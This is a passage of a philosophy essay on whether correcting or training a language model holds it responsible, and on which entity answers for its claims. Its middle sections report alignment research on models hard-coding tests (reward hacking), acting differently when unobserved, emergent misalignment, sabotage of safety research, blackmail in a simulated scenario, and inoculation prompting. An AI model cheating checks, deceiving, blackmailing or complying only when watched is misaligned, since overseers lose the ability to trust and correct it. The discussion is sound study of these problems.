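How a user responds to a model's plea would help to show whether she is holding it responsible or managing it. Suppose the model outputs, "Your first question was about the largest city." If she checks, finds that this is true and withdraws her complaint, she was treating the model as something that could be in the right. Suppose instead that it outputs, "I'm only a language model and can make mistakes." Like "He's only a child", this invites her to stop expecting the model to answer for what it said. If she finds the reply evasive, she is still taking the participant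 attitude. If she shrugs and opens a new chat, she has probably given up that attitude or never had it.

### Can one correction involve both attitudes?

Strawson says that the two attitudes are profoundly opposed but not altogether exclusive. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to work out how far they exclude each other and why, but he considered his attempts failures. Strawson did not take up the problem.

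Strawson gives cases in which the participant and objective attitudes mix. Parents cannot take either in its pure form, because a young child is not yet fully capable of being held responsible but is becoming so. They gradually shift towards the participant attitude, and what begin as rehearsals of blame gradually become real blame. A psychoanalyst suspends ordinary reactions to a patient so that suspending them will become less necessary. So a trainer's attitude towards a learner isn't necessarily purely objective.

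Someone can want to change another person's behaviour and still hold that person responsible for it. Carla hopes that Anna will stop saying "Sydney", but she is still arguing with Anna rather than managing her. Strawson accepts that blame regulates behaviour, but he objects to treating it only as a device for doing so, because our practices of blaming also express how we regard one another. McGeer (2014) reads his position as "avowedly consequentialist", so that the good effects of these practices are part of his defence of them. On either reading, a user can write one sentence both to express her annoyance about "Sydney" and to get the right answer for her quiz.

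It is harder to find both attitudes in the engineer. She may want to produce a model that users can argue with, and that is a little like the analyst's aim. But a parent who trains a child also argues with the child, however clumsily, while the engineer need never argue with the model. If there is a compromise here, it is split between the engineer, who trains the model, and the user, who argues with it. Strawson's parents could adjust the balance as the child matured, but the user can't see how training is going and the engineer may never see the argument.

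### Blame as a move in a conversation

The philosopher Gary Watson developed Strawson's account by describing our practices of holding people responsible as "incipient forms of communication". Michael McKenna made this into a full theory in *Conversation and Responsibility*. He argues that an action has a meaning, somewhat as an utterance does, because it shows the moral quality of the agent's will. Someone who resents the action is replying to that meaning. The agent can then continue the exchange with an apology, a justification or an excuse.

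Botting (2016), in *A dialectical model of moral address*, explains that by holding someone responsible McKenna means overt praise or blame directed at that person. A rating doesn't fit this description, because Emil addresses nobody and the model has no turn to reply. The user's complaint fits much better, because she is in an actual conversation with the model. The possible replies to her are close to those in Brandom's scheme, and a model can output any of them.

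It is less clear what the model's original answer shows about its will. If Anna confidently names a capital she has only guessed, she may not care whether she misleads her friends. A model's overconfident answer misleads people just as easily, but it may show nothing about how the model regards them. The fact that raters like confident answers doesn't settle this, since a person's carelessness may also come from years of getting away with it.

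If blame is a form of address, it also seems to require someone who can understand it. *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998), which defends Strawson's view of free will, discusses Watson's point that the most evil people may be unreceptive to moral appeals, so their evil would excuse them. Wallace traces this to a more general problem, that Strawson's theory seems to count only actual members of the moral community as responsible. Someone who denies that a model can be responsible just because nobody has admitted it to that community is relying on this feature of the theory, which Wallace considers one of its "damning problems". An inability to understand blame would be a better reason.

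### Does a demand to a model misfire?

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall makes the requirement on the listener explicit. Suppose a man is standing on Anna's foot. She can tell him it hurts, which gives him a reason to move that would be just as good coming from a stranger. Or she can demand that he move, and so claim the authority to require it. Darwall holds that a demand presupposes a listener who can recognise this authority and act because of it. If the man couldn't, her words might still get him to move, but only in the way a push would.

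A demand addressed to something that cannot recognise authority would misfire, much as a wedding misfires if the person conducting it has no power to marry anyone. A user who tells a model "You told me the opposite a minute ago" implies that the model owes them an explanation, and that demand could misfire in this way. But the user also points out that two claims conflict, which is a reason to withdraw one of them whoever mentions it. This part of the correction can succeed even if the model cannot recognise the user's authority.

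Models do output explanations when users complain, but they might do so only because explanations usually follow complaints in their training text. A false complaint would help test this. Suppose a user who has not yet asked about Australia types, "You told me the opposite a minute ago." If the model apologises, it has accepted a baseless complaint. If it points out that the conversation hasn't mentioned Australia, it has at least distinguished a baseless complaint from a valid one. This is only part of what Darwall requires, because a model could check the transcript accurately without treating anyone as entitled to an explanation.

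### Accountability without looking for a mind

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, holds that an AI system can be accountable if it has sufficiently strong commitments to the relevant norms. He proposes conditions that a system's behaviour could meet, without first settling whether the system has beliefs or experiences. The commitments he means are to norms such as traffic laws, whereas Brandom's are to particular claims, which a speaker can take on simply by making an assertion.

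In Fleig-Goldstein's test, the tester chooses a goal, such as giving true answers, and looks for the limits on the system's performance, such as too little time, too little memory or misleading information. Any system can be described as doing as well as possible within some set of limits, so the tester then changes the limits. If the system changes its strategy and again does as well as the new limits allow, it has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity towards the goal. He argues that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for being committed to the goal.

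Commitments in this sense come in degrees. One vegan eats meat when a restaurant offers nothing else, while another would do so only when starving on an island. Fleig-Goldstein compares the conditions under which each gives way. If F(a) is the set of conditions under which system a fails, then a is more strongly committed than b when

F(a) ⊊ F(b),

that is, when b fails wherever a does and in some other conditions too. Often neither set contains the other. We can't use this rule to rank a vegan who gives way only to hunger against one who gives way only to avoid an awkward dinner.

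Fleig-Goldstein thinks a deployed model can have a genuine commitment to rational norms that is limited by its susceptibility to misleading prompts. He recalls that GPT-3, an early model, would often agree when told that 3 + 3 is 7, whereas GPT-4 kept to 6. His example of failure is an image generator that apologises for including an unwanted elephant and then draws another.

Whether a failure deserves blame depends on the limitation that caused it. One example is a driver who misses a change in the speed limit.

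| Kind of limit | Why the driver missed the sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Excusable | A car was overtaking her illegally and dangerously | Wrong, but not blameworthy |
| Forgivable | She was overwhelmed by work | Wrong and blameworthy, but still a competent driver |
| Competence-undermining | She was drunk, and did the same thing twice more | Wrong, but no longer accountable as a driver |

The first and last rows correspond roughly to Strawson's two kinds of plea. The middle row is where resentment would be fitting.

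### How well do the conditions work?

The test for commitment separates some models sensibly. Of the models Ma and colleagues tried on maths problems, Qwen3 would count as more committed to right answers than Llama 3.2, which went along with nearly everything and may be quite committed to agreeing. The test also doesn't reward stubbornness, because a committed system has to use good information as well as resist bad information.

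But too many things pass the test. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster which fetches its own bread, and orders more when the bread runs out, is committed to toasting. He is even willing to say the same of a stream that takes a new route downhill around an obstacle, though he thinks such commitments are too weak for responsibility. Making the commitment stronger doesn't seem to help, because a large river gets past far more obstacles and still never takes a turn that is wrong by its own standards. These examples lack any distinction between failing to reach an end and making a mistake, and Brandom's notion of a normative attitude was meant to supply that distinction.

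The line between excusable and competence-undermining limits is also unclear for a model with fixed weights. Fleig-Goldstein draws it partly by asking whether the agent can improve: excusable limits are those it can't reasonably be expected to improve, and competence-undermining ones prevent it from improving enough. A model that says "Sydney" again in every new chat cannot change this by itself, so its error could fall under either description. He admits that the criterion is partial, and thinks people will have to decide which unfamiliar AI failures to tolerate. He may be right, but then the verdict on a model depends heavily on that decision.

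The account also has Watson's difficulty with evil. Suppose a con man with no commitment to honesty tells a buyer that a wrecked car is sound. Fleig-Goldstein recognises no agents who are competent but beyond reform, so if nothing could make the con man honest, he counts as incompetent, and locking him up is a precaution rather than something he deserves. Whether or not this is right about punishment, the con man is surely answerable for what he said about the car. He made the claim, the buyer relied on it, and she can demand that he justify it. So being answerable for a claim can't require a strong commitment to honesty.

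Even if a model passed the test, giving it reasons might only be an easy way to manage it. Fleig-Goldstein borrows a scale from Michael Levin that orders systems by the most efficient way to influence them. It runs from clocks, which a mechanic has to adjust, through pigeons, which can be trained with rewards, to systems that respond to good reasons. On this scale, arguing with such a model is the most efficient way to influence it. A user could argue with it for that reason alone, while keeping a wholly objective attitude toward it. Strawson would say that she was only pretending to reason with the model, even though her reasons were good and the model changed its answer because of them.

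### What people feel and what is fitting

A user may feel real resentment towards a model that contradicts itself, but this does not show that the model is responsible, any more than swearing at a printer shows that the printer is. This is consistent with Strawson's view that our reactive attitudes as a whole neither need nor permit a justification from outside, because he still allows particular attitudes to be criticised from within, through his two kinds of plea. Whether models are suitable objects of resentment is a question of this internal sort. *Once More to the Limits of Evil* follows Strawson's method of learning what responsibility requires by asking when resentment is fitting.

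A model's apology does little to show whether correcting it is a way of holding it responsible or of managing it. Fleig-Goldstein cites research suggesting that dogs look guilty when they expect a scolding, even if they have done nothing wrong, though many owners take the look as a sign that the dog knows it has misbehaved. A model's apology might likewise be a response to the user's displeasure rather than to the error.

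A user can also have good reason to sound resentful when resentment is not fitting. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, notes that the results of expressing an attitude may justify expressing it even when having it would be unjustified. If scolding a model led it to check its answers, that would give the user a reason to scold it without showing that it deserved the scolding.

The engineer's detachment proves just as little about the model. Strawson observes that we sometimes take the objective attitude toward ordinary adults, for instance out of curiosity, to guide policy or to escape the strain of dealing with them. A manager's staff are still capable of argument even if she studies them only as figures on a chart.

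### Correcting without blaming

When Carla says "It's Canberra," she need not resent Anna. On Strawson's account there is nothing to resent, because Anna made an honest mistake and showed no ill will. Anna still has to defend her claim or give it up, so a speaker can be answerable for a claim without being to blame for it. A speaker is to blame when she lies or doesn't care whether what she says is true.

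This matters because some arguments that models can't be accountable are about moral agency. Fenoglio describes one that draws on Strawson and the political philosopher Hannah Arendt: authorship requires accountability, and language models can have neither because they lack moral agency. But a model could be an unsuitable object for resentment and still be answerable for "Sydney", unless every kind of answerability requires moral agency.

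Philosophical work on blame gives some support for keeping the two apart. Brink and Nelkin (2024) report that philosophers have no agreed account of blame, and that some analyses focus on a negative judgment of a person and others on emotions such as resentment. Macnamara, in *Holding others responsible*, distinguishes holding someone accountable from making a deep moral appraisal of her. Even serious wrongs may not call for hostility. Menges, in *How Not to Defend Moral Blame*, mentions Watson's examples of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who confronted their oppressors without blaming them in an objectionable way.

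So a user can argue with a model without resenting it, but only if she is open to losing the argument. Suppose she insists that Australia's capital is Perth, and the model replies that parliament sits in Canberra. If she treats this as an objection she has to answer, she is dealing with the model much as Carla deals with Anna. If she only rewords her prompt until the model says "Perth", she is managing it.

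## Does feedback teach a norm or only where the norm is enforced?

A user who argues with a model treats it as if it could have learned why "Sydney" was wrong. But training may have taught it only to avoid "Sydney" where someone is likely to object. The model's behavior outside training should show which it learned.

Suppose Anna plays a quiz game in which the worst answer wins, and her friends cheer when she says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. She doesn't conclude that she may say the same thing at dinner, because she knows that the game allows wrong answers. If they had cheered that answer in an ordinary quiz, she might have learned that people like confident guesses. So someone who treats feedback as a judgment of whether she followed a norm should learn different things from the same reward, depending on whether the norm permitted what she did. She should also follow the norm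 when nobody is checking.

A learner that has only been conditioned should do whatever earned the reward, but this prediction does less to distinguish conditioning from learning a norm than it seems to. Pigeons trained to peck at one light also peck at similar ones, and a pigeon that gets grain only while a green lamp is on soon pecks only then, even though the lamp isn't a permission. To tell whether a learner treats a label as a permission or only as a cue, we need to know whether it responds to what the label means.

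| Situation | Learner that has only been conditioned | Learner that takes feedback as a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody assesses the new case | Does what earned rewards in similar cases | Applies the norm anyway |
| A label permitted the rewarded act | May do it whenever the label is present | Takes it to be allowed there and concludes nothing about other cases |
| A similar label forbids the act | May do it anyway | Doesn't do it |

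### Can a reward teach more than a price?

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė et al., 2026) argues that training by reward cannot teach norms. It compares a trained model to a driver who slows down for a speed camera and speeds up after it. The driver treats the fine as a price and may choose to pay it when in enough of a hurry. By contrast, an email agent that holds a norm against breaking confidences doesn't consider whether the deal it is negotiating is valuable enough to justify disclosing a private message. The deal is no reason to disclose the message, though a threat to somebody's safety might be.

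The central part of the argument can be put in five steps.

1. Training changes a model only through rewards for behaviour that somebody, or some program, scores.
2. A reward can represent a norm only as a price for breaking it, which the model weighs against what it would gain.
3. Training charges this price only when the scorer notices a violation.
4. Training also rewards success, and sometimes only an unnoticed violation succeeds.
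5. Training therefore favours a model that complies where it would be caught over one that always complies.

The argument carries over to claims. Suppose a model has no idea how many people live in a certain small town. "I don't know" scores 0. An invented figure scores 1 if the rater accepts it and −c if she catches it, which she does with probability p. The average score for inventing is

(1 − p) − pc,

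which is above zero whenever p is less than 1/(1 + c). With a penalty of 4, inventing pays if raters catch fewer than one invention in five. A penalty of 19 lowers this to one in twenty, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. The highest-scoring model would invent figures for obscure towns and admit ignorance about famous ones.

### How good are the premises?

The third step is true almost by definition, but it proves little on its own. Two models that behave identically wherever the scorer would notice a violation receive the same penalties, so the penalties can't favour either model. But any finite set of ratings also fits many norms, just as the pupil's sums fitted both "add two" and "add two up to 1000". If that were enough to show that training can't teach a norm, it would also show that nobody can teach a pupil to add.

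The fourth step breaks the tie, but how strongly it does so depends on how often an unnoticed violation is the only way to succeed. Baum and colleagues accept that they can give the direction of the effect but not its size. They cite several studies in which some models acted differently when they expected no assessment. They also report that one study found such a difference in only five of 25 models, and another found that recognising a test rarely changed a model's behaviour.

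The second step is the most doubtful because it moves from what a reward represents to how the trained model decides. If Turner is right that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, it could strengthen a way of handling email in which disclosure never comes up as an option. The training formula would then weigh the penalty for disclosure against other rewards, but the trained model would not. Baum and colleagues allow that something like a real constraint might emerge inside a network, but they argue that nothing in training selects for it and that no test of behaviour could confirm it, since a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. That is a good reason to be cautious about trusting a model, but it doesn't show that the model has only learned to weigh the penalty against other rewards.

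### Would the same argument apply to children?

Parents catch only some lies. They also praise good marks, and sometimes a child can get that praise only by lying without being caught. By the third and fourth steps, upbringing should favour children who are honest only when they might be caught. Some children do learn to behave this way, but many adults keep other people's secrets even when they could tell them without anyone finding out.

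Baum and colleagues offer two reasons why we trust adults even though we can't always observe them. First, we can hold a colleague to account afterwards, whereas a model has no lasting interests that a sanction could affect. Second, people have a claim to weigh reasons and make exceptions for themselves, a claim that machines lack by default. Both reasons concern when we may rely on someone, and neither explains how a child could learn a norm that a model could not.

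A better explanation would start from the first step, since rewards are only part of an upbringing. Children also hear reasons, watch what others do and correct their younger brothers. Developers give models written principles too, but Baum and colleagues answer that the text is only an input, and that scored behaviour alone shapes how a model acts on it. This seems wrong about language models, because pretraining shapes how they respond to rules and reasons before anyone scores their answers. In a footnote, Baum and colleagues concede that training on demonstrations or explanatory documents attaches no penalty to violations, so their claim about penalties doesn't apply to it. Such data still don't show a model what to do when nobody would notice a violation. The argument therefore concerns reward alone and leaves open what a model could learn from reward combined with other training, which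 is how both children and models learn.

### The same act with and without permission

Experiments have tested the prediction about permission more directly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the finding that prompted many of them. In 2025, Betley and others trained models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then also gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on the same code did not have this effect in the original tests when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security.

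This looks like Anna's quiz game. Later that year, two teams developed the idea into a technique called inoculation prompting. The developer adds a sentence requesting or describing an unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, trains the model on examples of that behaviour, and leaves the sentence out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered questions on other subjects the same way. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish," the model afterwards answered in English, though still often in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered in Spanish about 60% of the time, but when the prompts for the Spanish half had included the same sentence, it reliably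 answered in French.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on solutions to coding problems that cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one visible test. A model later cheated less and solved more problems properly if its training prompts had told it to write code that passed only that test. Four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from changing the prompt after training. Tan and colleagues likewise found that a placebo sentence about writing code gave no protection, while a similar sentence that mentioned subtle errors in the code did.

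The models in both studies learned by imitating examples, but the effect also appears in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, among other things. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), a training prompt that called cheating acceptable prevented this spread more reliably than the other remedies in that study.

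Jose and Stastny reproduced the result with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. In one condition, they added to the prompt that the only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating counted as aligned behaviour "in this case". Models learned to cheat with or without this addition. Those that learned without it scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misconduct in other situations, such as framing a colleague to gain influence, while those that learned with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

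Replications have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from inoculation prompting in other open models. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) cite evidence that it only partially protects against the cheating itself in reinforcement learning. They also report that Anthropic has used it in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

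Where the technique works, we can't predict what a model will learn just from which outputs were rewarded, because the same act generalizes in one case and not in the other. We would expect this if the model treated the reward as a judgment of an act that was allowed in one setting and forbidden elsewhere.

### Permission or mere expectation?

Tan and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the added sentence makes the behaviour less surprising. When a model learns by imitation, its loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that example. If it gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6, and training changes the weights a lot. If the sentence about Spanish raises the probability to 90%, the loss is only 0.1, so there is little left to learn, whether or not the sentence gives the model permission to speak Spanish.

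Some effective inoculation sentences don't permit anything. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three sets of training data by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant," which, if anything, condemns the behaviour. Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly a sentence brought out the behaviour before training, the better it usually worked as an inoculation. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four settings where the comparison worked.

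Permission and expectation often go together. The rules of Anna's quiz game, for example, make wrong answers both allowed and unsurprising. But when a known liar joins the dinner, his friends expect him to lie even though they don't think he is allowed to. A learner that responds to permission should treat the liar differently from the quiz player. The experiments so far suggest that expectation is enough for inoculation.

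### What brings the behaviour back?

If Anna's friends start the quiz game again, she will go back to naming wrong capitals, but that would not mean she had missed the point of the game. Similarly, it proves little that a model's behaviour returns with the training sentence. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time with the sentence and almost never without it. The paper calls the behaviour "prompt-conditioned rather than deeply internalized", but a person who understood a permission would also act on it only when it applied.

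She would not start lying about other things just because the game had started again. Dubiński and colleagues tested a closely similar case with GPT-4.1. They trained it to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for these and for truthful, helpful answers to everything else. They then asked it eight open questions unrelated to trivia. With the training prompt in place, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the wrong trivia answers used in training, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. The prompt had not permitted misaligned answers to these questions, so it seems to have worked more like the green lamp, as a signal for a whole way of answering.

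Sentences with the opposite meaning can have a similar effect. "You are a model that gives right answers to trivia questions" also brought out misaligned answers in the version trained on another model's answers, but none in the version trained on its own. The source of the training examples therefore matters, though training Qwen3-32B on its own answers helped much less.

The security class example also looks weaker after a retest by Dubiński and colleagues. They wrapped ordinary questions in phrases about preparing class materials, like those in the training data, and added that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this wrapping and almost never without it. GPT-4o gave them only 0.3% of the time with the wrapping.

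Other work suggests the same. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the label and found that a negated version of the training sentence often still brought out the behaviour, though this varied widely between training runs. Wichers and colleagues considerably weakened an inoculation against sycophancy by changing one word, telling the model to "respond" rather than "behave" as if the user's solution were right. A person would take both instructions to permit much the same thing.

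The models respond to more than the wording of a prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that bring a behaviour back most strongly are those that produce internal activity similar to that produced by the training prompt, and that this similarity predicts the effect better than similarity between the texts does. But two sentences can produce similar activity because they share a subject, even if one allows what the other forbids. The models appear to learn the subject of a permission more reliably than what it allows.

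### Being told and believing

Anna doesn't need a reminder before every round that wrong answers are allowed in the game. If permission matters because it leads the learner to believe the act is allowed, then already believing this should have the same effect. Jose and Stastny tested the idea by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents, such as magazine articles, that presented cheating on tests as helping developers find weaknesses. The model came to describe cheating favourably, kept to this view in debates and judged its own cheating more kindly.

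The researchers then rewarded the model for cheating, without any permission in the prompt. Its misconduct scores in other situations ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run with neither the documents nor the permission. The documents had raised misconduct somewhat before any rewards, but rewarding cheating raised it much further.

Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override an existing association between cheating and bad character. Documents that introduced a new association, between cheating and particular ethical views, did lead models to express those views after they learned to cheat. Similarly, an employee may repeat the company's line that padding expenses is harmless, but still come to think of herself as a cheat once she does it. We would then say she never really believed the line. The same may be true of the model, in which case its statements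 about what is allowed would be poor evidence of the norm, if any, that guides what it learns.

### Does training on reasons help?

Several developers now train models on written principles and the reasons for them. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a model learns to reason about written rules before it acts. The aim is for the model to be right for the right reasons, which Baum and colleagues say reward cannot achieve. But they accept that editing the rules can change such a model's behavior without retraining.

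Baum and colleagues cite a study in which training of this kind reduced o3's covert rule-breaking from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 tests unlike those used in training. This is consistent with the model extending a norm to new cases. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the study found that this awareness improved its behaviour, so we don't know how much of the gain would remain outside tests.

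Anthropic's work on teaching its models the reasons behind its constitution raises the same difficulty. Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail in 96% of runs of one simulated scenario. According to Baum and colleagues, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that later models never did so after training on documents based on the constitution and on stories about ethical AI. They treat this result as evidence only about cases where somebody would notice a violation. They may be right about the models' reliability, but this training did not rely on penalties, so their claim that a model can learn a norm only as a price does not cover it.

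Jose and Stastny's results give a separate reason for caution. Documents had made their model endorse a view, but that view did not guide what the model learned later. Jose and Stastny also report that alignment didn't improve when Khursheed and colleagues added such documents to training on conversations that follow written rules.

Exceptions would better test whether a model has learned the reason for a rule. A model that understands why messages are confidential should keep one private even when disclosing it would close a deal, but pass it on to the right person when it reveals a threat to somebody's life. A model that has learned only "never forward private messages" would fail the second case, and one that has learned only to avoid a penalty might fail the first if the deal were valuable enough. Such a test couldn't show what the model does when unobserved.

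### Learning a rule from exclusion

All these models had already seen the relevant norms in pretraining, which makes it hard to tell what the feedback taught them. Wynn and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 48 arbitrary norms, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". A small model joined two others in discussing difficult exam questions. If its message broke the group's norm, the others replied "No response." and withheld their reasoning. No weights changed, so the small model had to work out the norm from the conversations. Being excluded from an exchange of reasons is closer to Carla's challenge than receiving a low rating is, although the small model was never told what it had done wrong.

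The newcomer largely failed to learn the norms when it had only a record of its last ten discussions. It did better when another component, sometimes a much larger model, analyzed the group's writing and edited the newcomer's messages, but results still varied greatly between norms.

Wynn and colleagues also gave the other models habits that the group did not enforce. The newcomer copied these too, and the versions that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. In one case the norm required a certain symbol. The component's description correctly included it, but also demanded another symbol and the words "side" and "velmish", which were only habits. This is the opposite of following a norm only where somebody enforces it, and a learner that can't tell a habit from a norm has not yet understood why the group refused.

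Children also copy pointless actions. In the research that Wynn and colleagues cite, children often copy these actions because they think they are norms, and preschoolers copy less when copying has a downside for them. To see whether models would also become more selective, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the other models wordy habits, such as writing a sonnet before each answer. The newcomer's accuracy and its compliance with the real norm both fell steeply, by more than half with the strongest component.

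The researchers conclude that the models kept copying regardless of the disadvantage. The word limit may have caused some of the fall by itself, since it left less room for reasoning and for norms that require long answers. The newcomer was also a very small model, and its task was harder than learning that "Sydney" is wrong, because the refusals came without reasons and there were no reasons behind the norms. A preschooler who skips a pointless step when it becomes a nuisance has at least distinguished it from what adults insist on, but the newcomer showed little sign of making that distinction.

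## Who is being held responsible: the deployed model, the training process or the developer?

Suppose that in March many users report that a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. The developer collects new comparisons about capitals and trains another version, released in June, that answers "Canberra". If Anna had made this mistake, the same person would have made the claim, lost her right to it when Carla challenged her, and changed her mind. With the model, it is hard to find any one thing that did all three. The March version produced the sentence, but its weights have not changed, and anyone who still runs a copy can get "Sydney" from it. The reports went to the developer, whose staff never thought Sydney was the capital. The June version answers correctly but may never have made the mistake.

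The third test for a sanction is whether it falls on the one who made the claim. If the March version of a model made the claim and training on the reports changed only the June version, the training looks rather like punishing an intruder's brother. But "the model" can mean several things, and whether the training passes the test depends on which one we mean.

### Five candidates

| Candidate | Makes claims? | Receives assessments? | Changes because of them? | Lasts? | Can answer a challenge? |
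|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed weights | Only when a computer runs them | People assess them, but nothing reaches them | No | Yes | Only when a computer runs them |
| The single conversation | It contains the sentence "Sydney is the capital" | Typed corrections | Yes, until it ends | Usually not for long | It can contain a reply with reasons |
| The character the model presents | It seems to | Users address their corrections to it | Perhaps, from one version to the next | Often through several versions | Only through a conversation |
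| The training process | No | Ratings and reports | Yes | As long as the developer runs it | No |
| The developer with its staff | Yes, but perhaps not this one | Reports, complaints and official questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No candidate clearly meets every criterion in the table. The conversation meets most of them but soon ends, and the developer meets most of them but may not have claimed that Sydney is the capital.

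### What a user talks to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents", virtual entities that each belong to the memory thread of a particular conversation. On his definition, quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whatever goes on inside it. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has some. So a quasi-agent need not be responsible for anything, but the notion helps to identify which thing a user is correcting.

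*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) attributes to Chalmers three reasons for ruling out the model. A model is an abstract object that might never be run on any computer, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different conversations. The last reason matters most for scorekeeping. The March weights may produce "Sydney" for one user and "Canberra" for another in the same minute, so a single score for the weights would contain a contradiction that neither user had seen.

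A user who corrects a model isn't holding a particular machine responsible. Beckmann and Butlin explain that successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while each server handles many conversations at once. A user who typed "It's Canberra" might therefore be correcting a machine in Texas for a claim made by one in New York. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts Chalmers's comparison with the shopping cart on a retail website, which also runs on machines around the world even though the shopper has only one cart.

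The two remaining possibilities are the virtual instance and the thread. A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. A thread is a series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation's history from the one before. They differ only when the model changes partway through a conversation. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia in March and the model outputs "Sydney." She returns to the chat in June, after the service has switched to a new version, and types, "Are you sure?" The new version processes the whole transcript and outputs, "No, I was wrong. It's Canberra." Chalmers favours threads, so on his view the same interlocutor made the claim and withdrew it when challenged. Beckmann and Butlin prefer virtual instances, so on their view one instance withdrew a claim that another had made.

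Beckmann and Butlin base their view on how a model processes text. Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation with the next. He thinks this is too little for anything to persist, and calls the apparent conversation partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model stores intermediate results for each token and looks them up when it processes later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to these stored results, because each of the 80 layers has eight channels to each of the 100 earlier tokens. If a different model takes over, it has to calculate its own intermediate results, so the links break.

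The number is less impressive than it looks, because the model calculated those results from the transcript. If a server lost them halfway through a chat, another server with the same weights could recalculate them and carry on. A score also depends on what a speaker said rather than on the state of her brain. A company has to stand by a letter even if the clerk who wrote it has left, and a user can likewise keep one score for her chat from March to June. Scorekeeping therefore fits threads better than virtual instances. But a company exists apart from its letters, whereas a thread is only a series of computations with a shared transcript, so Birch could accept that the score is continuous and still doubt that it is anyone's score.

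Congdon thinks even threads are too large a unit. A developer could alternate two models token by token, and Congdon expects the reply would still be coherent, so he would trace each token only to the text before it and the weights that produced it. He is probably right that a coherent reply need not have a single source. But a single token is not a claim, and a user who disputes "Sydney is the capital of Australia" disputes the whole sentence. If two people wrote a letter by taking turns at each word and both signed it, both would have to answer for it.

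A typed correction therefore does fairly well on the third test. It arrives in the conversation that contains the disputed sentence, so it reaches whatever made the claim there, if anything did. Anna's amnesia was not an objection, and neither is the error's return in a new chat. The June release, by contrast, does not affect a chat that ended in March.

### One character, several versions

Users often think they are talking to a character, such as Claude, and the developer may keep its name and much of its manner from one version to the next. The same character could then give a wrong answer in March and, after an update, a right one in June. Beckmann and Butlin argue that earlier work on what counts as an individual in language models paid too little attention to such personas. Researchers have found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to character traits, which may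 explain why training on insecure code made models misbehave in other ways too. Feedback on one answer might therefore change the character, for instance by making it less willing to guess. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously two views on which a persona helps determine who the individual is, one that ties the persona to a conversation and one that ties it to a model.

A user can replace the assistant character with a single instruction. Congdon points out that a model told to play a villain will seem to have the opposite beliefs, and that a model told to act as a programming tool will output only code. If a user asks for a villain who lies about geography, saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia is part of the role, and correcting the assistant for it would be silly. The character therefore affects which sentences count toward the assistant's score, but this does not show that the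 character is responsible for them.

A newspaper may run an advice column under an invented name, Aunt Vera, while the journalists who write it come and go. When the June column withdraws what the March column said, readers may say that Aunt Vera has changed her mind, but a reader harmed by the March advice would complain to the newspaper. Piwek would see a chatbot's character in a similar way. He uses "chatbot conceit" to mean making text generators look like speakers by presenting their output as one side of a dialogue. The comparison isn't exact, because a journalist wrote every column and could defend it, while nobody at the developer wrote "Sydney".

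### The case for the training process

Unlike the deployed model, the training process receives the verdicts, changes when the developer adds comparisons or refits the reward model, and lasts from March to June. If being held responsible only required changing in response to correction, the training process would be the best candidate.

But the training process never said anything about Australia. If customers complain that a baker's bread is too salty, he may change his recipe, but they complained to him, not to the recipe. The training process also can't reply to a complaint. If somebody asks why the March version said "Sydney", the engineers may find that the training data contained too many confused forum posts. That would explain what caused the error, whereas Carla asked Anna for a justification. And in Sellars's terms, training is what a trainer does to a trainee, so it would be odd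 if the training itself were the trainee.

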